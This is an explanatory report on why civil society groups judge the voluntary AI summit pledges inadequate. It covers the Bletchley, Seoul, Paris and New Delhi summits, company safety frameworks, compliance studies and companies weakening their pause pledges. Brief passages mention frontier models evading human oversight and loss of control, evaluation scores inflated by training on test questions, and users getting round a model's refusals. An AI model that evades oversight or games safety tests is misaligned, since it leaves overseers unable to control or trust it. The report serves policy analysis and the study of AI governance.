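# Why civil society groups say voluntary AI summit pledges are not enough

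## The summits, the pledges and the groups that objected

Since November 2023 governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Switzerland is to host a fifth in Geneva in 2027. At three of the four, AI companies joined in public promises about testing their products, limiting the dangers or sharing information. These commitments are voluntary, so no law requires them and no authority can enforce them. Ministers have presented them as a precedent for global standards. Several civil society groups (organisations that are neither government nor business, such as trade unions, charities and independent research institutes) think the commitments are not enough.

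The groups complain that the people most affected by AI had little say at the summits and that companies face no consequences for breaking their pledges. The strength of each complaint depends partly on what the companies promised, which changed a good deal from one summit to the next.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, convened the first summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks and benefits of such models. Companies joined a smaller session the next day, which produced an agreement on testing. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had joined the declaration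 but did not join the testing agreement.

That agreement is vaguer than some later descriptions of it. The published record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains no sentence in which a company commits to handing over a model. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests for national security, safety and societal risks. Developers accepted a responsibility to devise and run safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models built in their countries, before and after release, as far as their own laws allow. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays on the summits from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the agreement as a deal on state-led testing of new models before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report from May 2024, describes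 it as a promise by several firms to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) for testing before release.

The only milestone in the Bletchley statement applied to the British government, whose new AI Safety Institute was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, could test what companies chose to show it, but the statement gave it no right to see anything more.

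### Seoul, May 2024

The most detailed of the summit pledges came six months later. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the Bletchley companies and newcomers such as Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. The UK government's official web page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated on 7 February 2025 to add more signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

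The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an archive of AI policy documents, has a preamble and eight numbered clauses. The first four describe a procedure:

- **Assessing risk (clause I).** The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should take account of outside evaluations, for instance by independent testers or its home government, again as appropriate.
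- **Setting thresholds (clause II).** It sets the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models come to them. It explains how it chose these thresholds and gives specific examples.
- **Choosing safeguards (clause III).** It sets out how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
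- **Stopping (clause IV).** It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It goes on developing or deploying only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards is below the line. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be intolerable. It tests a new model, finds that it has this ability, and trains it to refuse such requests. The company then estimates how easily a determined user could get round the refusals, and it has promised to hold the model back if this would be too easy. The promise is serious, but the company chose the threshold, picked the safeguards and made the final estimate, and nobody outside the company has to agree with those decisions.

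The other four clauses concern follow-through. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work (VI). They also promise to be publicly transparent about how they are carrying out the pledge (VII), except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details they withhold with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, as appropriate. Finally, they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety plans and their adherence to those plans (VIII). The words "if at all" mean that a company that involved no outsiders could meet this clause by saying so.

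The only deadline is in the preamble, not in any of the eight clauses. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025. A safety framework sets out how a company measures severe risks and what it will do if they pass a set limit. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The preamble also lists good practices without dates, including attacking one's own models to find weaknesses, labelling AI-generated material and researching risks to society. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public.

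No clause appoints anyone to decide whether a company has kept its word. Clauses I, II, VII and VIII mention outsiders, but each qualifies their involvement with "as appropriate" or "if at all". A closing note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who would do this.

### Paris and New Delhi

The French summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the natural time to check which companies had met the Seoul deadline, but the governments' joint statement does not cover this. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They then turn to wider access to AI, energy use, the future of work and avoiding concentrated markets. The statement places no duty on any company, so there is no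 company deadline or action to check.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit statement. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quotes the US vice-president, JD Vance, warning the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The British objection was, on its face, partly the opposite. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a fellow peer that ministers agreed with much of the text but felt it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

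A year later in New Delhi, on 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced new company pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues report that 13 developers signed them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI. The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use the companies' systems, to help policymakers follow the effects on jobs and skills. The second is to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. The Indian ministry, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), said companies would have "flexibility" in the tools and methods they use for this testing.

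*The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, says the usage figures are due by the next summit but gives no date for the language testing. It adds that companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Companies use that framework to publish their own accounts of what they do, which is a weaker check than an inspection.

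Neither undertaking concerns severe risk. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the governments' declaration at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 at Paris and none at New Delhi. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. He said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome.

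### Why governments chose voluntary pledges

The British government set the pattern of voluntary pledges, partly because it thought it was too early for binding rules. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate because it wanted to encourage innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the government accepted that countries would eventually need binding rules for the most capable models, but argued that rules made too early could miss the real risks or soon be out of date.

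In the meantime, the UK government offered public testing. In *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the government press release that closed the Bletchley summit, Sunak said of the companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework." The Seoul text fits awkwardly with that statement because it leaves most of the assessment to the companies.

By May 2024 ministers were also citing the international reach of voluntary pledges. British law cannot readily bind a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, but a pledge can include any developer willing to sign. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Sunak called it a world first for so many companies from different parts of the globe to accept the same commitments, and said this set a precedent for global standards. When Computer Weekly asked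 the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and also pointed to the range of countries represented.

The case for voluntary pledges is reasonable if they are a first step, and several of their supporters treated them as one. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the Seoul pledge in a press release and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had already said at Bletchley that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. The critics disagree with the government about how long voluntary pledges can remain the only step.

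### The groups that objected

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London, set up by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, to study how data and AI affect people and society. It relies on policy research and surveys of what the British public expects from AI regulation, rather than speaking for a membership. The AI Now Institute, in New York, also does research but focuses more on the power of large technology companies, and argues for the public's interest against those companies' interests.

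Access Now and Amnesty International treat AI as a human rights issue. Access Now defends the digital rights of people at risk around the world and runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. Amnesty is a global membership movement that investigates abuses by governments and companies and campaigns for the people who suffer them. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that, after the New Delhi summit, Amnesty pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems, and said voluntary pledges were no substitute for enforceable regulation.

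Three British organisations coordinated an open letter in October 2023 criticising the plans for the Bletchley summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of trade unions in England and Wales, represents more than five million workers and is concerned about employers using AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people. Connected by Data, a small non-profit, campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation with individual supporters, campaigns against intrusive surveillance and for privacy and free expression online.

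### Who was heard, and what anyone can enforce

These groups often complain both that the pledges are not binding and that they had too little say in them, but a summit could fix one problem without fixing the other. A few governments and laboratories could privately agree on a treaty with inspections and heavy fines for companies that broke their promises, without consulting any union or rights group. A summit could also give workers and rights groups half the seats and still produce a statement that binds nobody.

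The New Delhi summit drew delegations from more than 100 countries and was the first of the series in the Global South, so governments that had been marginal at Seoul played a larger part. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, still criticises the company commitments as "pledges, not contracts" and separately objects that chief executives and heads of state had their own high-level forums while civil society had no equivalent. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a complaint about the Paris summit that concerned only enforcement, telling Computer Weekly that its statement contained "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms".

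The two overlap in one respect, because the people at a summit influence which harms its pledges cover. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, and the safety frameworks only to severe risks. Even full compliance would do little for someone wrongly accused of fraud because of a much simpler welfare algorithm.

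## The objection that affected people were left out

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group released an open letter to Rishi Sunak that called the event "a missed opportunity". More than 100 organisations and individuals had signed it. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* describes the signatories once as organisations, experts and campaigners and once as organisations alone, so the exact mix is unclear.

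Most of the signatories' members belonged to trade unions. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the union signatories included the AFL-CIO, an American federation with 12.5 million members, and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million in 167 countries. The TUC also listed human rights organisations (Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now), consumer groups, technology organisations such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, academics and members of the House of Lords.

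The signatories wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". Their examples included being fired by an algorithm and being "unfairly profiled for a loan based on your identity or postcode". They also named biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, and "discredited predictive policing", which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. They asked that the communities most exposed to such harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

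The letter's full text, which the TUC printed with its press release, contains nothing about voluntary pledges, most of which did not yet exist. Seven companies had published safety policies on 27 October, but the Bletchley testing agreement came three days after the letter and the Seoul commitments came the following May. The signatories objected to a closed guest list and a narrow agenda. Several of them later raised a separate objection to voluntary commitments.

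### From the guest list to the pledges

The objection is that excluding affected people from a summit weakens its pledges, because those who attend decide what counts as a "safety" problem, and that definition determines which harms the companies promise to prevent. By this reasoning, if nobody at the summit represents workers, benefit claimants or people under police surveillance, the promises will leave out harms at work, in welfare and in policing.

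The last step holds up well. A company could keep every promise it made at Seoul while an employer kept using software to choose whom to dismiss, because the employer had signed nothing and the software need not be a frontier model. Often the user is a government. When the letter came out, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions. On the morning of the summit, Damini Satija of Amnesty International UK added an example that is not in the letter. Sunak had just promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters, and she said he had ignored research showing that such systems discriminate.

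The first step is weaker, because the UK government had published the summit's scope by 25 September 2023, before any of the guests met. In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, it defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms to anyone from individuals to whole nations. These included psychological and economic harms, so dismissal by algorithm would qualify. But the government confined the summit mainly to two dangers, the misuse of powerful models (for instance in biological or cyber attacks) and the loss of human control over them. It planned to invite a small number of people "who have already done thinking in this area". So the scope probably shaped the guest list at least as much as the reverse.

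The timing of the complaint matters because a union invited in late October would have arrived at a meeting whose subject ministers had already chosen. Those the government consulted in September had a chance to change it, when the prime minister's representatives were talking to other countries and leading AI developers. Civil society also had some access then, through a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and separate meetings.

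### Who attended Bletchley

Some of the critics did attend. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 46 organisations under "academia and civil society", slightly more than the 40 or so under industry. They include Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But most of the 46 are universities, academies and research institutes, and Amnesty and Liberty are missing. There is also no trade union, so although the summit included people who study algorithmic management, it had no organisation that workers had chosen to represent them. The letter's description of civil society involvement as "selective and limited" is therefore more accurate than the claim that the government shut civil society out.

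The UK government could also point to its consultations before the summit. In its summary of them, it counted 24 events, at which participants raised discrimination, disinformation and job losses. It had partnered with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK, among others, and said the discussions had helped shape the summit. Participants could raise concerns at these meetings but could not decide what was done about them.

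The summit did discuss present harms. One of the eight roundtables on the first day, chaired by Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, covered AI's effects on society and concluded that known frontier models threatened democracy, civil rights and equality. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants asked for current harms to be addressed as urgently as frontier risks. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, one of the letter's three coordinators, said the influence of the few civil society groups present was visible in that summary, though she called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". In the same article, *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, published in the Deccan Herald after the New Delhi summit, she wrote that Bletchley had come closer than any later summit to bringing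 AI's advocates face to face with their critics.

The summary was a non-binding record of discussion, though. The civil society participants were dissatisfied enough to issue a joint statement, CDT's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), calling for regulation of established harms in areas such as pay, benefits and migration.

The government's better reply was that a two-day meeting cannot cover every harm. It had said in September that bias, discrimination and mass automation were serious, but were best dealt with through existing international processes and each country's domestic policy. This was reasonable in principle, and the Council of Europe, for example, was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But the other forums did not attract companies in the same way. The AI Now Institute has observed that technology executives come to the summits while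 they "studiously" ignore other global governance meetings. Leaving workplace and welfare harms to other forums therefore kept them out of the one international forum where heads of AI companies were making promises.

### Were the frontier risks remote?

The signatories accused the summit of "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI, meaning risks to human survival or civilisation. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak said these were "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if they materialised. He and the signatories seem to have agreed that the danger was some way off, but they disagreed about whether it should dominate the agenda.

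According to the chair's notes from the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the models of the day posed no existential risk and were relatively easy to control. They needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time, and had little ability to act in the real world. Another roundtable judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Both groups expected later models to be more capable.

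By late 2026, the limits that made the 2023 models easy to control have largely gone. AI agents plan and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they act on live websites and computer systems. They also find serious flaws in widely used software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The signatories were wrong if "remote" meant that dangerous abilities were a long way off. They may instead have meant that an existential catastrophe was improbable. Three years without one is weak evidence for that, and researchers still disagree about the odds.

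The case for acting on present harms does not depend on any of this. Someone who loses a job because of a faulty algorithmic score has lost it whether or not another model can help design a pathogen. The signatories could have dropped the word "remote" and kept all their examples. But AI's progress does weaken their claim that the summit was "overly focused" on the frontier. That claim was about priorities, and if frontier risks are close, the case for giving them so much of the agenda is stronger.

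They also argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This seems right for general institutions, since a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software gains staff, legal powers and experience that it could use on more capable systems. It seems less right for testing whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, which needs specialist scientists and secure facilities that an equality or employment regulator has little reason to have. The Bletchley participants noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive", which is true of policy in general, but the two did compete for seats and time at a summit with about 150 places and two days of meetings.

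### Seoul and Paris

The hosts of the Seoul summit made inclusion one of its themes. On 20 May 2024, the day before it opened, six South Korean groups complained that organisations critical of their government's AI policies "were not even invited". The six included People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the digital rights network Jinbonet and the lawyers' association Minbyun, which published the text as the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They also said the official website did not properly explain how the summit would run or which groups would take part. They argued that rules for AI should come from a forum open to all countries on equal terms, rather than "an elite club of a few developed countries".

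The groups also disputed what inclusion meant. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had talked about sharing the benefits of AI and respecting linguistic diversity. They replied that this treated developing countries and marginalised people as beneficiaries or consumers, when they should help govern the technology.

The UK government's list of Seoul participants supports much of the complaint. It names nine organisations from academia and civil society and 18 from industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute was there, but the only Korean bodies among the nine were two universities, and again there was no union. The summit produced the most detailed company pledges of the series, and the governments' own outcome dealt with "severe risks" such as models evading human oversight. Of the four summits, Seoul best supports the argument that a narrow guest list goes with narrow promises, although the British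 government had set the narrow scope about eight months earlier.

France organised its summit differently, with a steering committee and working groups that included civil society, and with more attention to AI in the public interest. Access Now attended the main event with some of its partners, mostly from the EU. It praised the French government's leadership and welcomed Current AI, a new public-interest fund. But it concluded that the organisers had invited few civil society organisations, especially from outside Europe and North America, and had given priority to speakers from technology companies. It wrote that civil society's role in global AI governance "remains ad-hoc and limited". Since Access Now was able to attend, it objected mainly to the absence of others and to how little the people attending could change.

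### New Delhi, where access was wide

The New Delhi summit is the best test of whether letting anyone attend solves the problem. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts recorded attendance at 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, and notes that the summit was the first in the series open to people without an invitation. The Indian government set up working groups, accredited events run by civil society organisations, and included some of their sessions in the main programme.

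Control of the programme was much less open. The day before the summit began, Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, described an analysis of the programme's 793 public events in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). The analysis found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Terms such as "Surveillance", "Discrimination" and "Caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. Counting titles is a rough method, since a panel on welfare technology might discuss discrimination without naming it in its title. After the event, the Institute for Human Rights and Business similarly found that job losses and exclusion from welfare systems were marginal or absent across more than 500 sessions.

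In *Global/India*, Amnesty International's response to the summit, Erika Guevara Rosas said that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start". She contrasted the praise for India's technology with Amnesty's research in the state of Telangana, which documented an automated public system that excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. The 2023 letter called for people like these to be included in the discussions, and their complaint is against a state government rather than an AI developer.

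"Woefully absent" is too strong a description of attendance. The Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition that includes companies, and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi held an official satellite event on 17 February. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* counts 144 people from civil society there, about 40% of the participants. The organisers paid for some 50 experts to travel to New Delhi, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also say they helped shape the companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI through two official expert groups. If so, participation changed the content of a summit pledge, which is consistent with the argument about the guest list. However, this is the organisers' own account, and Google and Amazon were among the event's sponsors.

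Staff of the same two organisations were far more critical of the summit as a whole. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) wrote that what academics and civil society groups discussed in New Delhi had little effect on what the summit decided. The organisers barred civil society from attending on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. The paper calls this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly ask civil society to speak on panels but keep it out of setting the agenda. The two accounts are compatible, because a group can improve the wording of a commitment on languages and still have no say in whether the summit seeks commitments on welfare or policing.

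The New Delhi summit also undermines the idea that attention to frontier risks had been crowding out present harms. AI safety had disappeared from the governments' declaration by 2026, but the concerns of workers and benefit claimants did not take its place. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argues that both France and India ran their summits as trade events to attract private investment, with more than $200 billion expected in India over two years. On that view, attracting investment took priority over the concerns of both the groups worried about dismissal by algorithm and those worried about losing control of AI.

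### Whether to attend at all

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked fellow campaigners, "Should we even engage?" Its essay *Reframing Impact* (2026) gives several reasons for staying away. Governments and industry had consistently spent the second day of each summit in closed conversations, with very few civil society representatives. The official channels for participation were often box-ticking exercises. Campaigns against the AI industry had more force in national politics or in local fights over data centres, and a small organisation that spends months preparing for a summit has less time for those campaigns.

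Attendance can also do harm if a rights group's presence makes a weak agreement look broadly supported. The AI Now Institute warned that endorsing voluntary arrangements "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. This concern conflicts with the demand for an equal seat, because attending without power over the agenda may help the host more than the people the group represents.

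The institute still saw some value in taking part. Bletchley's focus on future dangers had started a debate about existing ones, and the public-interest theme in Paris had given campaigners a chance to talk about the market power of large technology companies. For New Delhi, it launched a series of conversations with the Aapti Institute and The Maybe to challenge the official themes. This let it use the attention the summit attracted without relying on the organisers for a place on the programme, but it still had no vote on the outcome.

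## The objection that nothing enforces the pledges

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, was one of the few civil society participants in the room when Sunak announced the Bletchley agreement on testing. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but said the consensus among companies would remain "fragile" until publicly accountable lawmakers wrote it into national rules. She also asked why developers would change a product to make it safer if that might reduce their profits.

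Her question is the core of the enforcement objection. A safety promise is easy to keep while the safe choice is also the profitable one. The pledges matter most, and are most likely to fail, when a company has spent heavily on training a model, finds that it may be dangerous, and knows that a rival is about to release its own. The company then has a strong reason to interpret its promise in its own favour, and under the summit pledges no outsider can demand to see the evidence, overrule that interpretation or penalise the company.

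Companies already had reasons to avoid a disaster before they signed any pledge, since customers, staff and investors would punish them for one. Those reasons are weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when nobody can trace it to the company.

Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised the Seoul commitments in May 2024. She told the Guardian, in remarks quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could draw the line "from the perspective of the people affected". This goes further than asking for penalties, because companies would still control the thresholds if a regulator fined them only for crossing ones they had written themselves.

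The AI Now Institute made a stronger claim in January 2026, when it warned of an illusion of progress. Kak had argued that the pledges might not hold. The institute now argued that they could do harm even if nobody broke them, because they lend legitimacy to self-regulation when the industry needs enforceable rules. Ministers have less need to pass a law if they can point to 16 signatures.

### What voluntary testing allowed

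The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published four days before the Seoul commitments, is the most detailed account of the problem. Its researchers spoke to dozens of people working on AI evaluations in industry, universities and civil society, and concluded that the companies had too much control over the testing AISI was trying to do.

Companies controlled AISI's access to their models. AISI could usually only send prompts to a model and study the answers, without seeing its training data. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, and a tester who cannot inspect the data may not notice. Companies also decided which version to hand over. Small later changes can override a model's safety features, so the institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the version AISI tests differs from the one released to the public. Evaluators told the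 researchers that commercial incentives also influenced the choice of tests, favouring those for performance and risks to a company's reputation over those for wider harms to society.

Even with a perfect test, AISI would have had no power to block a release or attach conditions to one. The institute compared this to testing a new drug against standards that the manufacturer alone had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

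Legal powers would solve only some of these problems. A law could give testers access to training data and let them stop a release, but it could not by itself make the tests good. The same researchers found that evaluating a model reveals little about the safety of a product built on it, because that depends on who uses the product and where. Test results would also still go out of date unless the law required new tests after significant updates.

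The early record supported the critics. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given AISI access to their newest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute said three of the four major developers had not done so. It treated this as non-compliance because, it said, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised such access before Bletchley. The published Bletchley statement contains no such promise, so a company could reply that it had broken no pledge. That defence does little to help the case for voluntary pledges, since nobody can hold a company to a promise when people dispute whether it was made.

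AISI's access to models then improved. *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) reports that in May 2024 AISI published its first technical results, which revealed vulnerabilities in models it had tested the month before. AISI did not name the models. In November and December 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Two of the leading developers therefore submitted important models to government testers without a law requiring it. But they could have declined, and AISI could not have stopped either release.

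### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 and described the release as experimental. About three weeks later it published a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model, but this first version contained little about safety tests. A fuller version followed on 28 April, more than a month after the release.

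In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say whether government bodies had tested Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. It also said that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

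Google can defend its timing because the Seoul wording sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Its position on outside testers is weaker, because it had promised to be open about their role in assessing risks but named AISI only after a journalist asked. A fair-minded person might well conclude that Google broke that promise.

The parliamentarians could embarrass Google, and Google could deny the charge, but nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had kept its pledge.

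### How many promises companies kept

The most systematic study covers an earlier set of voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These were not summit pledges, but they address some of the same topics, including outside testing, security and public reporting, and ten of the 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

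The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but only five companies scored anything and none scored above two-thirds, so the average cannot be higher than 21%.)

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to reveal how it protects its model weights. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its commitment without saying so. Other scores are too generous. Several companies passed the tests on labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without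 the commitments. Its safest finding is that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories in February 2025 and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of that promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group considered the risk thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft. Its grades depend on its own view of what a good framework contains.

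The signatories do better if judged only by whether they published a framework. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and ten of those were among the original 16 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing qualifying: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

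The gaps remained in the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework. The reviewers were also still asking Mistral for a full one.

The Seoul text specifies what a company's framework should contain, so publishing one does not by itself fulfill the pledge. METR compared the 12 frameworks and found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Cohere's framework had none of the three, although thresholds and a willingness to stop are central to the pledge it signed.

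### Promises that companies rewrote

Kak's question about profit applies most directly to the Seoul promise to stop when a model's risks stay above the company's own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached such a threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The reviewers said these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

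The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its letter grades are matters of opinion. Changes to the companies' frameworks are easier to check because the frameworks are public. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, and the index traces the retreat on pausing to version 3.0, from February 2026.

It is unclear whether any of this broke the Seoul commitments. A company that announces a weaker framework and explains why can claim to be following the procedure in the text that AGORA reproduces. But a framework that lets a company continue past its own limit because a rival has done so is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop.

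The companies reason that a careful developer that pauses alone may lose its influence over the technology and leave less careful ones in front. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. If they are right that no company can safely stop alone, that is a good argument for a rule binding all of them, and Kak said something very similar at Bletchley.

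Governments can stop a release when they have the legal power. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic's public release of its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive. A summit pledge would not have given any government the authority to issue such an order. The order does not prove that the decision was wise or that export controls are a good way to regulate AI safety.

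### What the pledges achieved

The record is still better than the word "voluntary" might suggest. METR's first survey of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had frameworks, including all the leading American developers, whose models pose most of the risks described in the Seoul text. Several of the companies without frameworks, such as IBM and Samsung, play a much smaller part in frontier AI development.

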